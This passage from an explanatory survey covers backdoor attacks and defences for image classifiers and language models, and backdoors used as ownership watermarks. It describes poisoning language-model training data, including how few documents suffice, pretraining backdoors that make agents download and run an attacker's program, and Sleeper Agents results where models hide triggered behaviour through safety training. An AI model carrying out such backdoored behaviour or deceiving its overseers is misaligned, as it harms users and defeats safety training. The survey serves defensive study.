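3. Remove the labels from the other half and fine-tune the whole network on both halves. This is semi-supervised learning, in which the unlabelled images still help to shape the features.

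A low error marks an image as suspicious in ABL but trustworthy in DBD. This is because DBD's frozen layers still give a frog image with the trigger the features of a frog, so the final layers have trouble fitting the label "ship" to it. The cropping and recolouring also damage many triggers before the network can learn them.

On CIFAR-10, DBD reduced the ASR to 0.96% for BadNets, 1.73% for Blended and 0.39% for WaNet, with clean accuracy between 91% and 93%. When Huang and colleagues replaced the self-supervised features with ordinary ones but kept the rest of the method, the ASR was above 98% for every attack. With self-supervised features and an ordinary final layer, the ASR was between 5% and 13%, but accuracy was only about 82%. The self-supervised first stage therefore blocks most of the backdoor, and the last stage mainly restores accuracy.

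Huang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker optimised a trigger to make poisoned images cluster even without labels. The attack's ASR was 99.70% against ordinary training but 1.02% against DBD, probably because the trigger suited the attacker's own network and not a newly trained one.

Narcissus does better, with an ASR of 73.6% in the 2026 experiments. This is perhaps because its trigger is made of features that distinguish the target class, which a network can learn without labels. On CIFAR-100, even Blended had an ASR of 99.7%. DBD is also slow. It took 13,691 seconds on CIFAR-10, while ordinary training of the same network took 1,052.

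### PDB: a backdoor of the defender's own

Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, don't try to find the poisoned images. In their method, PDB, the defender plants a second backdoor that is meant to override the attacker's. The defender adds a secret trigger to some training images and changes their labels by a reversible rule h. Once the model is in use, the defender adds the same trigger D to every input and reverses the rule:

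answer = h⁻¹( f(D(x)) )

Suppose the rule moves each label to the next class, and the classes include frog (6), horse (7) and ship (8). For a picture of a frog with the defender's trigger, the network should output 7, which the defender converts back to 6. If the picture also carries an attacker's trigger for "ship", the defender's trigger has to override it for the answer to remain "frog".

If the attacker's trigger overrides the defender's, the network outputs 8 and the defender converts it to 7, "horse". This answer is wrong, but it doesn't count towards the ASR because it isn't the target label. A low ASR is therefore weaker evidence that PDB works than it is for other defences, and experimenters should also check how often triggered images receive their correct labels.

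PDB relies on the defender's backdoor being stronger than the attacker's, which is plausible because the defender runs the training and the attacker doesn't know the secret trigger. In the 2026 comparison, the average attack success rate with PDB was 1.5% across ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 81.7% with an 18-layer ResNet but 91.2% with a close variant, so the loss of accuracy may be due more to the settings than to the method.

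### Meta-Sift: finding clean images before training

Many of the defences in earlier sections need a small set of clean images, and a developer whose data all comes from the web may have to pick them out of the poisoned dataset. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much these defences weaken when a few of the chosen images are poisoned. With 1,000 clean traffic-sign images, I-BAU reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor to 12.58%. When eight of the 1,000 were poisoned, the ASR was 81.82%. A frequency-based detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it had 100 clean examples, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

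Selecting images at random is too risky at these tolerances, because 1,000 images from a dataset with 5% poison would include about 50 poisoned ones. People were good but not perfect at spotting false labels, and did little better than chance at spotting clean-label poison.

Meta-Sift's premise is that poisoning shifts the data, so a model trained only on clean images will make large errors on poisoned ones. It looks for the division of the dataset that makes this error as large as possible:

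maximise over S: the error on the images outside S of a model trained on S

Because trying every possible S would take far too long, Meta-Sift gives each image a weight for how likely it is to belong in S, and adjusts the weights and the model together. It repeats this with randomly altered copies of the images, combines the weights and keeps the images that seem most likely to be clean. It doesn't have to find every clean image, because some defences need less than 1% of a dataset.

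Zeng and colleagues report that every image Meta-Sift selected was clean under a wide range of attacks, in tests covering four datasets and twelve attack settings. The method assumes that poisoned images cause extra error, which would not hold for a poisoned image that closely resembles clean data. In tests by Abad and colleagues, Meta-Sift was the only defence that worked on the full ImageNet, where PDB failed.

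### Decoy shortcuts

The 2026 method again assumes that networks learn backdoors quickly, but it adds a small side branch to capture the backdoor. The branch runs from the input directly to the final classifier, in parallel with the main network, and the defender deletes it after training. For an 18-layer ResNet, the branch has only three convolutional blocks. A branch this simple can quickly learn a trigger but not what ships look like, so it should learn most of the backdoor.

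During training, the prediction combines those of the main network, P_main, and the branch, P_branch:

P = w · P_main + (1 − w) · P_branch

w = H_main / (H_main + H_branch)

H is the entropy of each prediction, as in STRIP, so the less certain part gets more weight. If the entropy on an image is 0.9 for the main network and 0.1 for the branch, w is 0.9. This lets the main network learn the easy clean images that the branch learned first.

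It would also let the main network learn the backdoor, so after the first pass the method adds four terms to the training loss. Two push the main network and the branch apart in their features and predictions. A third keeps the branch consistent with the previous pass, and the fourth keeps each part away from what the other learned in that pass.

The table gives the ASR, in per cent, for seven of the ten attacks that the method's designers ran on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet. The last row gives the average clean accuracy over all ten.

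| Attack | No defence | ABL | DBD | CBD | PDB | Decoy shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Blended | 99.8 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 15.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | 95.8 | 19.9 | 0.1 | 79.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Input-Aware | 95.2 | 94.2 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| SIG | 64.8 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 16.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Label-consistent | 94.7 | 2.7 | 14.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
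| Narcissus | 99.4 | 41.7 | 73.6 | 24.8 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Average clean accuracy | 94.5 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 93.4 |

The decoy method took 1,332 seconds in the timing test, about a quarter longer than ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, models trained with it had an average attack success rate of 0.01% across five attacks.

These results are excellent, but they depend on the design of the branch. With a different network, the standard branch of two blocks reduced WaNet's ASR to 1.33%, but the ASR was 81.71% with one block and 80.41% with three. Removing the part of each block that highlights important regions of the image had much the same effect as changing the number of blocks. The defence blocked BadNets and Blended at every branch size tested. The designers suggest starting with the standard branch and adjusting it when a new attack appears, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger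 can't measure the ASR, so has no easy way to tell when the branch needs adjusting.

The designers tried three adaptive attacks, including one that made poisoned images slower to learn and another that discouraged the branch from learning them. The ASR was at most 1.90%. Each time, the attacker had optimised the trigger on their own copy of the network, and the trigger lost the intended effect when the defender trained a new one. A trigger that any network learns slowly would be a harder test.

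### Guarantees by voting

All the results so far come from testing against particular attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction.

Partition aggregation gets such a proof by dividing the dataset into parts that share no images, training a separate model on each part, and letting the models vote on every input. An altered image can influence only the model trained on the part that contains it.

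Suppose 250 models vote on an image, with 140 votes for "frog", 90 for "ship" and 20 for other classes. At worst, changing one part of the training data turns one "frog" vote into a "ship" vote, which cuts the 50-vote lead by two. After 25 changes, the vote is 115 to 115. The prediction therefore stays "frog" after changes to 25 parts if ties go to "frog", and 24 if they go to "ship".

If the image in this example carries a trigger and no more than 24 parts are poisoned, the guarantee means that the same training procedure on clean data would also have produced the answer "frog" for this exact image, trigger included. "Frog" may still be wrong, because the trigger might cover the object or, like an adversarial patch, fool clean models too. A guarantee for the original photograph doesn't extend to a version with a trigger, because the models may vote differently on it. The defender therefore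 has to count the votes again for each input.

The limit also applies to the number of changed parts, not the number of poisoned images. Adding 24 poisoned images changes at most 24 parts. But if the defender assigns images to parts by their content, altering an image may move it from one part to another and so change both. A limit of 24 parts might then cover only 12 altered images.

Even a unanimous vote of 250 to 0 can be overturned by changes to more than 125 parts. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee therefore covers at most 125 added images, or 0.25% of the dataset. A BadNets attack at a 5% poisoning rate uses 2,500 images, about ten for every part. The guarantee is still useful against attacks that need only a couple of dozen images.

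Using more parts raises the limit but gives each model less training data. With 250 parts, each model trains on 200 CIFAR-10 images, about 20 per class, and will be much less accurate than one trained on all 50,000. Training takes roughly the same total computation, since each image still goes to only one model, but every prediction requires running all 250 models.

### Randomised smoothing

RAB, from 2022, uses random noise instead of splitting the dataset into parts. The defender trains many models, each on a copy of the whole dataset with fresh noise added to every image, and the models vote on a noisy version of the input. If the noise is strong compared with the trigger, it makes the poisoned and clean datasets look almost alike, so the vote can't differ much between them.

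The proof sets a limit R on the combined size of the changes to the training images. If P images carry a trigger of size s, the condition is

s · √P < R

With 100 poisoned images, the trigger must be smaller than R/10, and with 2,500 it must be smaller than R/50, so such guarantees cover only faint triggers or small numbers of poisoned images. More noise raises R, but it also hides the objects in the pictures and lowers accuracy. Noise on the pixels doesn't protect against false labels, so a proof must handle those separately. The method takes more computation than partition aggregation because every model trains on the full dataset.

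Li and colleagues, who built BackdoorBox, consider certified defences weak and inefficient because their assumptions don't hold in practice. Huang and colleagues also call them generally weaker than defences without proofs. This criticism is fair for the usual attacks, which poison far more images than the proofs allow. But defences without proofs can give inconsistent results. With ABL, for example, the attack success rate (ASR) of SIG on GTSRB was 5% in one set of experiments and 100% in another.

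## Backdoors in language models

An attacker who targets an image classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list, but one who targets a generative language model can aim for almost any kind of output, because the model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such models, includes backdoors that make a model refuse ordinary requests, comply with harmful ones ("jailbreaking"), write about a subject with a chosen sentiment, or get mathematical problems wrong. If the model is an agent that runs commands and operates other software, a backdoor can also make it take an action the attacker has chosen.

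### Triggers made of words, grammar and style

Much of the earlier research on text used classifiers. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the toolkit OpenBackdoor and compared four kinds of trigger on short film reviews labelled positive or negative. The attacker inserts a rare word, adds a fixed sentence, or rewrites the review in a particular grammatical structure or style.

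Rare words were the easiest to notice. They raised the reviews' perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, by 413 on average, while an added sentence lowered it by 142. Rewriting is less conspicuous but can change the meaning. On a scale where 100 means identical, similarity to the original was 93 after adding a rare word, 66 after changing the structure and 59 after changing the style. A rewritten negative review may no longer be clearly negative, so a model without a backdoor might also label it positive. Even models trained without poisoned data gave about 20% of triggered reviews the target label.

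A topic can also be a trigger. As with the green cars in image data, the attacker then doesn't have to insert anything, because users will raise the topic themselves.

### Scoring open-ended output

To calculate an attack success rate (ASR), experimenters need a rule for which outputs count as successful attacks. If the attacker's target is a fixed sentence, they can search the outputs for it. They use a classifier to detect a change of language or sentiment, and usually use another language model as a judge to detect compliance with harmful requests. Mistakes by the classifier or judge cause errors in the ASR.

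The behaviour may also occur without the trigger, so Li and colleagues report the attack success rate both with and without it. Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 84% of harmful requests before poisoning. After poisoning, the average over five attacks was 88.9% with the trigger, only about five points above the original model, and 57.6% without it.

### Where the poison enters

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining uses a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, uses example requests paired with good answers. Preference training uses comparisons between answers, through either reinforcement learning from human feedback or a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO).

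Anyone who publishes on the web can try to poison pretraining data. Datasets for later training stages are smaller and more closely controlled, so an attacker would need to supply one or work for a contractor who does. In instruction tuning, the attacker pairs requests that contain the trigger with the answers they want. In preference training, they mark the harmful answer as the better one whenever the trigger is present.

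BackdoorLLM also covers attacks that need no poisoned data. BadEdit changes the model's weights directly, another attack steers its internal activations, and BadChain puts a false reasoning step into the worked examples in a prompt.

### 250 documents

Researchers used to measure pretraining attacks by the share of the data that was poisoned. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites work in which the effects of poisoning 0.01% to 0.1% of the data survived later training. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, even 0.01% is 26 million tokens, which suggested that large models were hard to poison.

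Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the same numbers of poisoned documents on models of different sizes. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each configuration with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, which made 72 models in total.

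Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

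The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. They had much the same effect on both models, although their share of the largest model's data was more than 20 times smaller.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In the first, Souly and colleagues resumed training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the ASR when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

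The figure of 250 applies to one very simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not apply instruction or preference training to the pretrained models. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

### Getting into the data and surviving later training

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments posted on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

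0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to target roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The estimate relies on one public filtering pipeline and does not account for sites' protections against automated posting. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims.

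In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents with clean instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made an agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program.

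When the trigger was a kind of file path that occurs naturally in users' requests, the final ASR was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, in order of model size. When the trigger was a rare string placed in the agent's input, the largest model's ASR was 10.5%. Poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact worked far better than those that imitated conversations, which reached an ASR of only 3.2% with the file paths. Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

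These rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³²

If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a p of about 8% would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure. A p this low is still dangerous, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times.

At the default rate, the data contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts. A few hundred documents can teach a model to write gibberish, but there is no evidence that so few can make a finished agent run a malicious command.

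Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, although the number needed depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a hidden software call in a 4-billion-parameter model. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

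Larger models aren't always more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over another without a trigger. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, preferences shifted by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest pretrained model. After clean instruction tuning, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. Clean tuning may overwrite a general preference more easily than a rule that applies only when a trigger appears.

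### BenchDoor: poisoned data that developers want

A poisoned dataset is more dangerous if developers have a reason to choose it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) considers data that raises a model's benchmark score while planting a backdoor. In one scenario, the attacker supplies a poisoned training set and does not change the test set. In three others, the attacker poisons the test questions, and a developer trains on them directly, on rewritten versions, or on rewritten versions with near-copies removed. In the fifth, the attacker controls both sets and adds the same shortcut to each.

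The experiments covered multiple-choice questions, tweet sentiment and open-ended answers, using one Qwen model and one Gemma model for each task. At poisoning rates of 2% to 10%, scores rose in all 30 combinations, and the ASR on new triggered inputs was between 82% and 100%.

For the multiple-choice and tweet tasks, the baseline was a model with no additional fine-tuning, so a clean version of the same data might have raised the score just as much. When only the training set was poisoned, the multiple-choice gains were just 2.3 and 3.6 points. The larger gains in the other scenarios come largely from training on the test data or learning the shared shortcut. The results show that useful data can still improve a model when it is poisoned, which is enough to make the attack plausible. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not test whether developers would adopt the data.

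Rewriting removed every rare-word trigger but kept nearly all triggers based on a topic or the format of the answer options. Preference training was harder to attack, and under DPO the attack success rate was at most 30%.

### Sleeper Agents and its replications

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training. It is unrelated to the image attack called Sleeper Agent. The researchers trained Claude models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One version then repeated a hostile phrase, and another wrote harmful code when the prompt gave a certain year. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers provoke, all failed to remove the backdoors. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial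 training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour.

The experiment showed that safety training can leave a hidden behaviour intact. The researchers had planted the behaviour, so the result isn't evidence that such behaviour arises by itself.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later replication of the hostile-phrase version using Llama models. The replicators tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on pirate-style answers. Some of the backdoored models had been "distilled", meaning trained on answers that a model wrote after reasoning step by step, with the reasoning deleted. The optimiser is the algorithm that updated the weights when the backdoor was planted.

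| Model | Distilled | Optimiser | Ordinary answers remove it? | Pirate answers remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly | yes |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | no | yes |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | no | yes |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | no | mostly |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | no | no |

In this replication, distilled backdoors were less durable, not more durable as the original researchers had found. The original researchers also linked persistence to larger models, but the most persistent backdoor in the replication was in a small one. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three sets of models from other researchers.

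The pirate training also did not fully remove the backdoor from the 70B models. It came back when the replicators trained them to speak normally again, much as retraining revived backdoors in repaired image models. The fine-tuning also reduced the models' ability on other tasks by a fair amount. The replicators started from models that had already had safety training, unlike those in the original experiments, so their results don't refute the original findings, but they make it hard to predict from one backdoored model how another will respond.

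### OpenBackdoor and BackdoorLLM

Both toolkits let researchers run many attacks through one procedure, but for different kinds of model.

| | OpenBackdoor (2022) | BackdoorLLM (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | mainly BERT, a text classifier in these tests | six generative models, including Llama and Mistral |
| Attacks | 12, using words, sentences, grammar or style | 8: five by poisoned data, three by weights, activations or reasoning |
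| Defences | 5 | 7 |
| Tasks | sentiment, toxicity, spam and news topics | sentiment, refusal, jailbreaking, toxicity, bias and mathematics |
| Measures | ASR, clean accuracy, perplexity, grammar errors, similarity of meaning | ASR with and without the trigger, perplexity |

OpenBackdoor separates attackers who release datasets, general pretrained models and models tuned for a task. The distinction matters because users often train a downloaded model further. After fine-tuning, two backdoored pretrained models kept a strong backdoor on only one or two of four tasks. Six attacks were tested on models tuned for short reviews. After further fine-tuning on a larger, clean set of long reviews, the attack success rate fell to between 10% and 20% for three of them and stayed above 60% for the other three.

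In BackdoorLLM, the ASR varied widely with the target behaviour. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average ASR was 96% for misclassifying sentiment and 84% for jailbreaking, but only 33% for steering the sentiment of free text. Weight editing was much less effective on Llama models than on the older and smaller GPT-2. BadChain generally worked better on models with stronger reasoning.

### Which image defences carry over

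Activation Clustering also works well on text classifiers. Cui and colleagues built a version called CUBE, which trains a model on the suspect data, groups the texts in feature space and keeps only the largest group for each label. At a 10% poisoning rate, it reduced the ASR of a rare-word attack from 100% to 15.9%, close to the 12.3% that remained after removing exactly the poisoned texts. Unlike filters that look for suspicious words, it also worked against triggers based on grammar and style.

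STRIP works poorly on text. The text version replaces words instead of blending images, and when it screened live inputs, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 78% and 97% for all four kinds of trigger. SCALE-UP has no direct equivalent for text because tokens are entries in a vocabulary and can't be multiplied like pixel values.

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) assumes that networks learn poisoned examples unusually fast, and this assumption looks promising. Wu and colleagues tested a filter that flags examples with a high training error, and it failed because the poisoned examples had a low error. Its AUROC was 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on the other two. Reversing the ranking, as ABL would, gives 0.971 on the first task and 1.000 on the others, but these results cover only their supervised fine-tuning attacks after two passes through the data.

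Voting defences need models whose answers match exactly, which is rare in open-ended text. W2SDefense applies distillation from a teacher, as in Neural Attention Distillation, to language models, but the teacher must be clean. BEEAR, which resembles I-BAU, searches for one change to the model's internal word vectors that provokes harmful answers, then trains the model to answer safely despite that change. The defender therefore has to guess what kind of harm to look for.

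Fine-tuning and pruning gave mixed results in BackdoorLLM. The table gives the average ASR over five attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Defence | Forced refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

The benchmark's defence comparison lists 96.1% for jailbreaking without a defence, but those figures duplicate its sentiment results. The correct baseline is 84.2%, from its main jailbreaking results. Against that baseline, fine-tuning, pruning and CROW had practically no effect on jailbreaking.

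### Defences made for language models

CROW fine-tunes a model to keep its internal activations consistent from layer to layer. CleanGen replaces tokens during generation when the suspect model assigns them a much higher probability than a reference model does. CleanGen's attack success rate of 42.2% is better than it looks, because the same backdoored models complied with 33.3% of harmful requests even without a trigger.

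ONION removes words that make a sentence less fluent. It reduced the success rate of the rare-word attack to 20.5% but left the rates for the other three kinds of trigger above 80%. RAP, which also screens inputs, caught more kinds of trigger but rejected so much clean text that the accuracy of an unpoisoned model fell from 91% to 46%.

Triggers are harder to reconstruct for language models than for image models. Reese and colleagues point out that tokens are discrete, so a search can't move gradually between words as it can between colours. There is also no short list of target labels to try. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) uses Piccolo, an earlier reconstruction method, to propose likely triggers, and then records which inputs produce the attacker's response. A defender learns to recognise triggered inputs from these examples. When the examples were correctly labelled,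 the defender needed about as many as the attacker had needed to plant the backdoor. Unlike a backdoor protected by a secret key, one that a model can learn from examples may therefore be learnable by a defender too. However, the search starts from the attacker's response, which a real defender may not know.

A defender who does know the trigger can try to make the model unlearn it by increasing the error on triggered examples. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why this can move the backdoor to another class instead. Suppose a triggered news story gets probabilities of 90% for "sport", the target, 8% for "business" and 2% for "world". One step of this unlearning changes the three scores in proportion to

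−0.10, +0.08 and +0.02

"Business" gains the most predictions, whatever the story is about. The attack success rate (ASR) falls because it counts only "sport" predictions, but the trigger still controls the answer. Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to produce the same prediction and similar internal features with and without the trigger. This reduced the shifting in their tests, but the method still requires a known or reconstructed trigger.

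In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found a possible way around that requirement. Their six models each contained up to eight backdoors, which changed the output's language, sentiment or capitalisation, or produced a fixed sentence. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, removing the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text alone had no such effect.

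To explain this, they measured how much each removal changed every component of the model on triggered text. If dᵢ(c) is the average change that removal i makes to component c, the distance between two removals is

Σ |dᵢ(c) − dⱼ(c)|

Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when this distance was small. A defender could therefore plant and remove their own backdoors, hoping to remove an unknown one as well. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) turned a similar idea into a complete defence and reported an ASR of about 1%. They call it knowledge-free, but its detection step compares the suspect model with a clean one.

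Fixed-sentence backdoors are the main problem for this approach. In Bouger and colleagues' Llama experiment, removing other kinds of backdoor left them almost fully active. The malicious command in Hu and colleagues' agents was also a fixed string, so removing unrelated backdoors might not protect against it.

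## Backdoors as proof of ownership for datasets and models

A backdoor that is hard to remove can help an owner recognise stolen work. The owner of a model or dataset plants a secret response and later queries a suspect model to see whether it gives the same response. If it does, the owner has evidence that somebody copied the model or trained on the data. Most papers call the planted response a watermark.

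An owner who sells a model controls its training and can check the mark before delivery, while one who publishes a dataset can alter only the data and has no control over which networks others train on it or how. Poison-only attacks can therefore mark a dataset, but training-controlled attacks such as Input-Aware can't.

### Marking a model with secret images

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, wanted to help companies whose customers might resell a model. They gave 100 abstract images random labels, such as "automobile", and added two of the images to every training batch. No pattern turns other images into triggers, so this is a backdoor only in a broad sense. The lack of such a pattern also makes the method safer for users, because a stranger who learns the secret images can't use them to make the model misread a stop sign.

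The marked networks gave each of the 100 images its planted label. Unmarked networks did so for seven of the 100 on CIFAR-10, one on CIFAR-100 and none on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary test images differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between marked and unmarked networks. If an unmarked ten-class model has a 10% chance of guessing each planted label, its chance of matching at least half of them is below 1 in 10²³.

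That calculation holds only if the owner fixed the list before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise, anybody could show 100 odd pictures to a competitor's model, write down its answers and present them as a secret key. Adi and colleagues prevent this with commitments, which work like sealed envelopes:

1. The owner picks the images and labels at random and computes a code for each. The code reveals nothing about its contents, and the owner can't later claim that it contained something else.
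2. The owner publishes the codes somewhere that records the date, such as a blockchain.
3. In a dispute, the owner opens the codes for a judge. The judge checks that the contents match, that the labels are wrong for those images, and that the suspect model gives nearly all of them.

Once the owner opens the codes, anyone who sees the images can retrain the model to give different outputs for them, so the same images may not work as proof again. The owner therefore needs a judge who won't leak the images, or several sets of images for separate disputes. Adi and colleagues also outlined a zero-knowledge proof that would convince the other side without revealing the remaining images, but left a practical version as an open problem.

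A thief might also plant a second mark in the stolen model and claim to be its owner. When Adi and colleagues tried this with 100 new images and then fine-tuned the model, the original mark survived and the new one weakened sharply. The dates on the two sets of codes would also show whose mark came first.

### DVBW: marking a dataset

*Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) proposed marking public datasets with the BadNets and Blended attacks. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a method called DVBW, intended for datasets that anyone can download but that are licensed only for research. If a company ignores the licence, the owner can usually only query its product.

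1. Before release, the owner adds a trigger to some of the examples, 10% in the main experiments, and changes their labels to a target label.
2. The owner publishes the marked dataset instead of the original.
3. To test a suspect model, the owner takes images from other classes and submits each one twice, with and without the trigger.
4. For each pair, the owner records how much the trigger raises the probability of the target label.
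5. A paired t-test checks whether the average rise exceeds a margin τ, which Li and colleagues set at 0.2.

If d is the average rise, s its standard deviation and m the number of pairs, the test statistic is

t = (d − τ) / (s / √m)

Suppose the owner submits 100 pairs and finds an average rise of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then

t = (0.75 − 0.2) / (0.3 / 10) ≈ 18.3

With 100 pairs, a t value above about 1.7 is significant at the 5% level, and this result is far above that. For an independent model, the average rise might be 0.01. With the same standard deviation, t would be about −6.3, which would not support the owner's claim.

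The margin keeps independent models from being flagged for copying when a pattern pasted onto the image slightly shifts their predictions. Without it, a rise of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.03 would be statistically significant (t = 3.3), although it would not be evidence of copying.

In the image experiments on CIFAR-10 and 200 classes of ImageNet, the average rise was between 0.72 and 0.99 for models trained on the marked data. It was close to zero for unmarked models, and also for marked models when the owner tried the wrong trigger. The method worked about as well on film reviews, encyclopaedia entries and social network graphs. Clean accuracy usually fell by less than two points, but on one set of Reddit graphs it dropped from 51.6% to 45.0%.

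The mark doesn't have to work every time. Li and colleagues derived a formula for the success rate the test needs. With 100 pairs, a margin of 0.2 and a target probability below 0.1 on clean images, a mark that works on about 40% of triggered images is enough at the 5% significance level.

When a service returns only a label, DVBW uses a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the predicted labels as if they were quantities. Class numbers have no meaningful order, so the researchers had to recommend a target label near the middle of the list to make the test reliable. The test identified every model trained on marked data, but with p-values as high as 0.018. Counting how often the trigger produces the target label would be a more natural test.

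### The risk to honest users

DVBW puts a working backdoor in every model trained on the marked dataset, including the models of people who obey the licence. Anyone who learns the trigger can choose those models' answers. The DVBW paper calls its marks harmless, but only in the sense that they hardly reduce clean accuracy.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, responded with a mark, UBW, which BackdoorBox also implements. It makes the model give wrong answers that nobody can choose in advance. In the dirty-label version, UBW-P, the owner adds a trigger to some images and gives each a random label. In the clean-label version, UBW-C, the owner optimises small changes to the images so that the trained network becomes wrong and uncertain when a trigger is present. To verify ownership, the owner checks whether the trigger lowers the probability of the correct label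 by more than a margin, here 0.25.

On CIFAR-10, the UBW-P trigger caused errors on 92.3% of test images and spread the predictions over many classes, whereas BadNets sent them all to one. UBW-P lowered the correct label's probability by 0.76 on average. UBW-C lowered it by 0.61, but clean accuracy was only 86.99%, compared with 92.53% for an unmarked model. An owner who wants people to use a dataset may find that loss hard to accept.

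An untargeted mark is also easier to confuse with ordinary fragility than a targeted one, because many patterns lower a network's confidence in the correct label but few push it towards one particular wrong label. When Li and colleagues tested a UBW-C model with a trigger from outside its training data, the probability of the correct label still fell by 0.19, a drop only slightly below the margin.

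UBW reduces the danger to honest users but doesn't remove it. Someone who knows the trigger can't make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign on demand, but can still prevent the car from recognising the stop sign.

### Using correct answers as the mark

In *Domain Watermark*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that any mark based on a backdoor must do some harm, because the owner recognises the model by its mistakes. They instead train the model to answer correctly on strange-looking images that other models get wrong.

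The owner first trains a generator that restyles images so that an ordinary classifier fails on them, while the objects stay the same. The restyled images would stand out in a dataset, so the owner doesn't publish them. Instead, the owner makes small changes to ordinary images, keeps their labels, and optimises the changes so that a network trained on these images also learns to recognise the restyled ones. A further term in the optimisation discourages the network from getting better at other unfamiliar styles, because that would make the mark less distinctive.

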